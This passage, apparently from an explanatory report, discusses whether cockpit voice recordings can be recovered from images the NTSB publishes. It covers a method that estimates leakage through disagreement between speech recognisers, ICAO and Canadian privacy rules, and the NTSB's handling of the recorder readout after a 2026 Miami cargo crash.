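All these choices depend on how much speech is left in the finished file, and the NTSB could find out by attacking the file itself. Chhaglani, Kandepuneni and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, propose a way to estimate the leakage even without knowing what the speakers said. They run several speech recognisers on the same audio. When the words are audible, the recognisers tend to produce similar text, and when they are not, each makes its own mistakes. The score is the average disagreement between pairs:

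c = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ dᵢⱼ

N is the number of recognisers, dᵢⱼ is the disagreement between recognisers i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every pair. A score near 1 suggests that little speech is recoverable. If neither recogniser in a pair finds any words, the method counts that as full disagreement.

The CLEAR team tested this with six recognisers, 100 short clips and a speech-removal program called Kirigami at 13 settings. Across the 1,300 combinations of clip and setting, the score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the errors of a seventh recogniser not used to compute it, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking.

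The method can also flag words that at least two recognisers find. In a smaller test at three settings, an average of 61.3% of the flagged words were correct. At the setting that left the most speech, people had said 74 words, and the method flagged 42, of which 32 were correct. The filter may have completely removed some of the words the method missed. Even so, a short list of flagged words would be weak evidence that a file is safe.

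The NTSB would not have to rely on such estimates, because it has the complete transcript, including the remarks its directors cut, and could compare the recovered words with the real ones. The differences between speakers are more useful to the Board. With Kirigami at a single setting, the seventh recogniser's error rate ranged from 45% to 100% across clips, averaging 61% for one man and 94% for a second speaker. An image setting that hides the captain's words might therefore leave the first officer's audible, so the Board would have to test each image instead of approving one standard format.

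A practical test might go like this:

1. Download the finished PDF as a member of the public would, and extract every image at its full stored resolution.
2. Rebuild the sound with several methods, including Griffin-Lim and a neural vocoder.
3. Run several recognisers on the result, and ask people who have not seen the transcript to write down what they hear.
4. Compare their answers with the full transcript.
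5. Ask other listeners, this time with the published transcript in front of them, whether they can make out a voice or its mood.

The last step matters because most people who download the file will have the transcript too.

Checking only for words would miss the problem Chae and Son found with speakers. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2026) audited four systems that turn sound into embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to describe it. An attacker with one two-second sample of each of five voices could identify the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 43% to 72%, depending on the system, compared with 20% for guessing. The system that leaked the most had the shortest list, with 512 numbers compared with as many as 2,048 for the others, so the amount of data doesn't reliably indicate how much it reveals.

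These figures come from only five speakers and from embeddings, whereas the NTSB publishes pictures, so they do not show how much a docket would reveal. They are still a reason to test for the voice separately from the words. The *FeatureSense* paper also reports that software could infer a speaker's age, gender and ethnicity after the words had been masked. Those facts are already public for the crew of an airliner. The families might want to keep signs of fear or strain private, but these studies concentrate on identity and personal traits.

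No test can guarantee that an image will stay safe as software improves. The Board could allow for this by publishing less detail than the test permits, but it would have to judge how much less.

### International and Canadian rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, a country should not release cockpit recordings or transcripts for purposes other than accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to investigations. Investigators may include in their final report only the parts of a transcript that bear on the analysis. Under a separate provision, countries are to keep the audio itself from the public.

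Like US law, Annex 13 treats sound more strictly than words. It does not limit how detailed a chart made from the sound may be, so an investigator outside the United States could make the same mistake as the NTSB. The risk is lower in practice because many countries publish a final report without a docket of the evidence behind it.

Canada's law on its Transportation Safety Board comes closer to a rule based on content. It makes every on-board recording privileged, and its definition of "on-board recording" includes a transcript or "substantial summary" of one. The board may use a recording in the interests of safety, but it may not knowingly pass on parts that are unrelated to the causes of an accident or to safety problems. The law also prohibits anyone, including people outside the agency, from knowingly communicating an on-board recording except as it allows.

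A Canadian who rebuilt a pilot's voice from an official image might therefore face a legal problem that the people who posted the UPS clips did not. How a court would rule is hard to predict, because a rebuilt clip is not the original recording and is not clearly a summary of it, and no Canadian court appears to have ruled on such a clip.

Canadian judges can order a recording released for a lawsuit if the interests of justice outweigh the privilege. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld such an order in 2022, in a case about an Air Canada crash at Halifax, and the parties had to keep the recording confidential. The American procedure is similar. The main difference is that Canada publishes less raw evidence, so there are fewer images to leak, but outsiders also have less evidence for checking the investigators' work.

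### Policy since June and the Miami crash

By early December the NTSB did not appear to have announced a new rule on images made from cockpit sound. In July the FAA issued guidance on preventing the loss of cockpit recordings, but it did not cover publishing their contents. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*, traces the guidance to Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, from which investigators never obtained a cockpit recording.

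In September 2026, a few months after the docket shutdown, an Amazon cargo jet crashed in Miami. The Boeing 767, operated by 21 Air, hit two vehicles and killed five people on the ground, but both pilots survived. According to Michigan Public's *Cargo jet tried to abort unsteady landing before Miami crash* (2026), Homendy wanted investigators to speak to the pilots before the Board released anything from the voice recorder. ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026) reported that she said the recorder held two hours of good-quality audio and promised a readout after the interviews. Doing the interviews first makes sense because a published readout could influence what the pilots remembered.

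The readout, released on 9 September, listed 22 timed entries covering the last six minutes. The NTSB (2026) quoted the aircraft's automated callouts word for word but paraphrased the pilots. It described three noises in the cautious style of a transcript, with phrases such as "sounds similar to the aircraft touching down". The Standard's *Pilot pressed on with landing despite warnings in Miami cargo crash* noted that the list did not identify which pilot had warned about the speed. The preliminary report of 1 October identified that pilot as the first officer, according to CBS News' *First officer warned that Amazon cargo plane was coming in too fast* (2026).

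Readers could do some analysis with this list. Fifty-eight seconds before the recording ended, the automated voice called "five hundred," and four seconds later it called "one hundred." The Standard concluded from the NTSB's information that the jet had dropped 400 feet in four seconds.

That is probably wrong. It would mean a descent of 6,000 feet a minute, but the jet had taken 14 seconds to go from 1,000 feet to 500, and the "forty" callout came 14 seconds after "one hundred". The "minimums" callout came four seconds after "one hundred", so the voice may have meant 100 feet above the minimum height for the approach. If so, the times fit a much steadier descent. Without any of the crew's voices, a written list gave outsiders enough information to make calculations and spot a likely error, but not the context that would have prevented the error.

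The Board's choice of words over pictures in Miami resembles what it did after Atlas Air Flight 3591 crashed near Houston in February 2019, so it is not evidence that the UPS case changed the Board's practice. Ten days after that crash, the Board released a preliminary account of the recording, which showed that the pilots lost control 18 seconds before impact, UPI (2019) reported. Experts were to produce the transcript later, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Cockpit voice recorder & flight data recorder reveal details*.

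The early accounts of the Miami crash also do not mention an unexplained noise, so investigators may have had no reason to make a spectrogram. On 1 October the investigation page, NTSB's *Runway Overrun of 21 Air Flight 7598* (2026), still included the written list and a statement that a group would prepare a transcript. Investigators would normally publish any sound study only when the docket opens.
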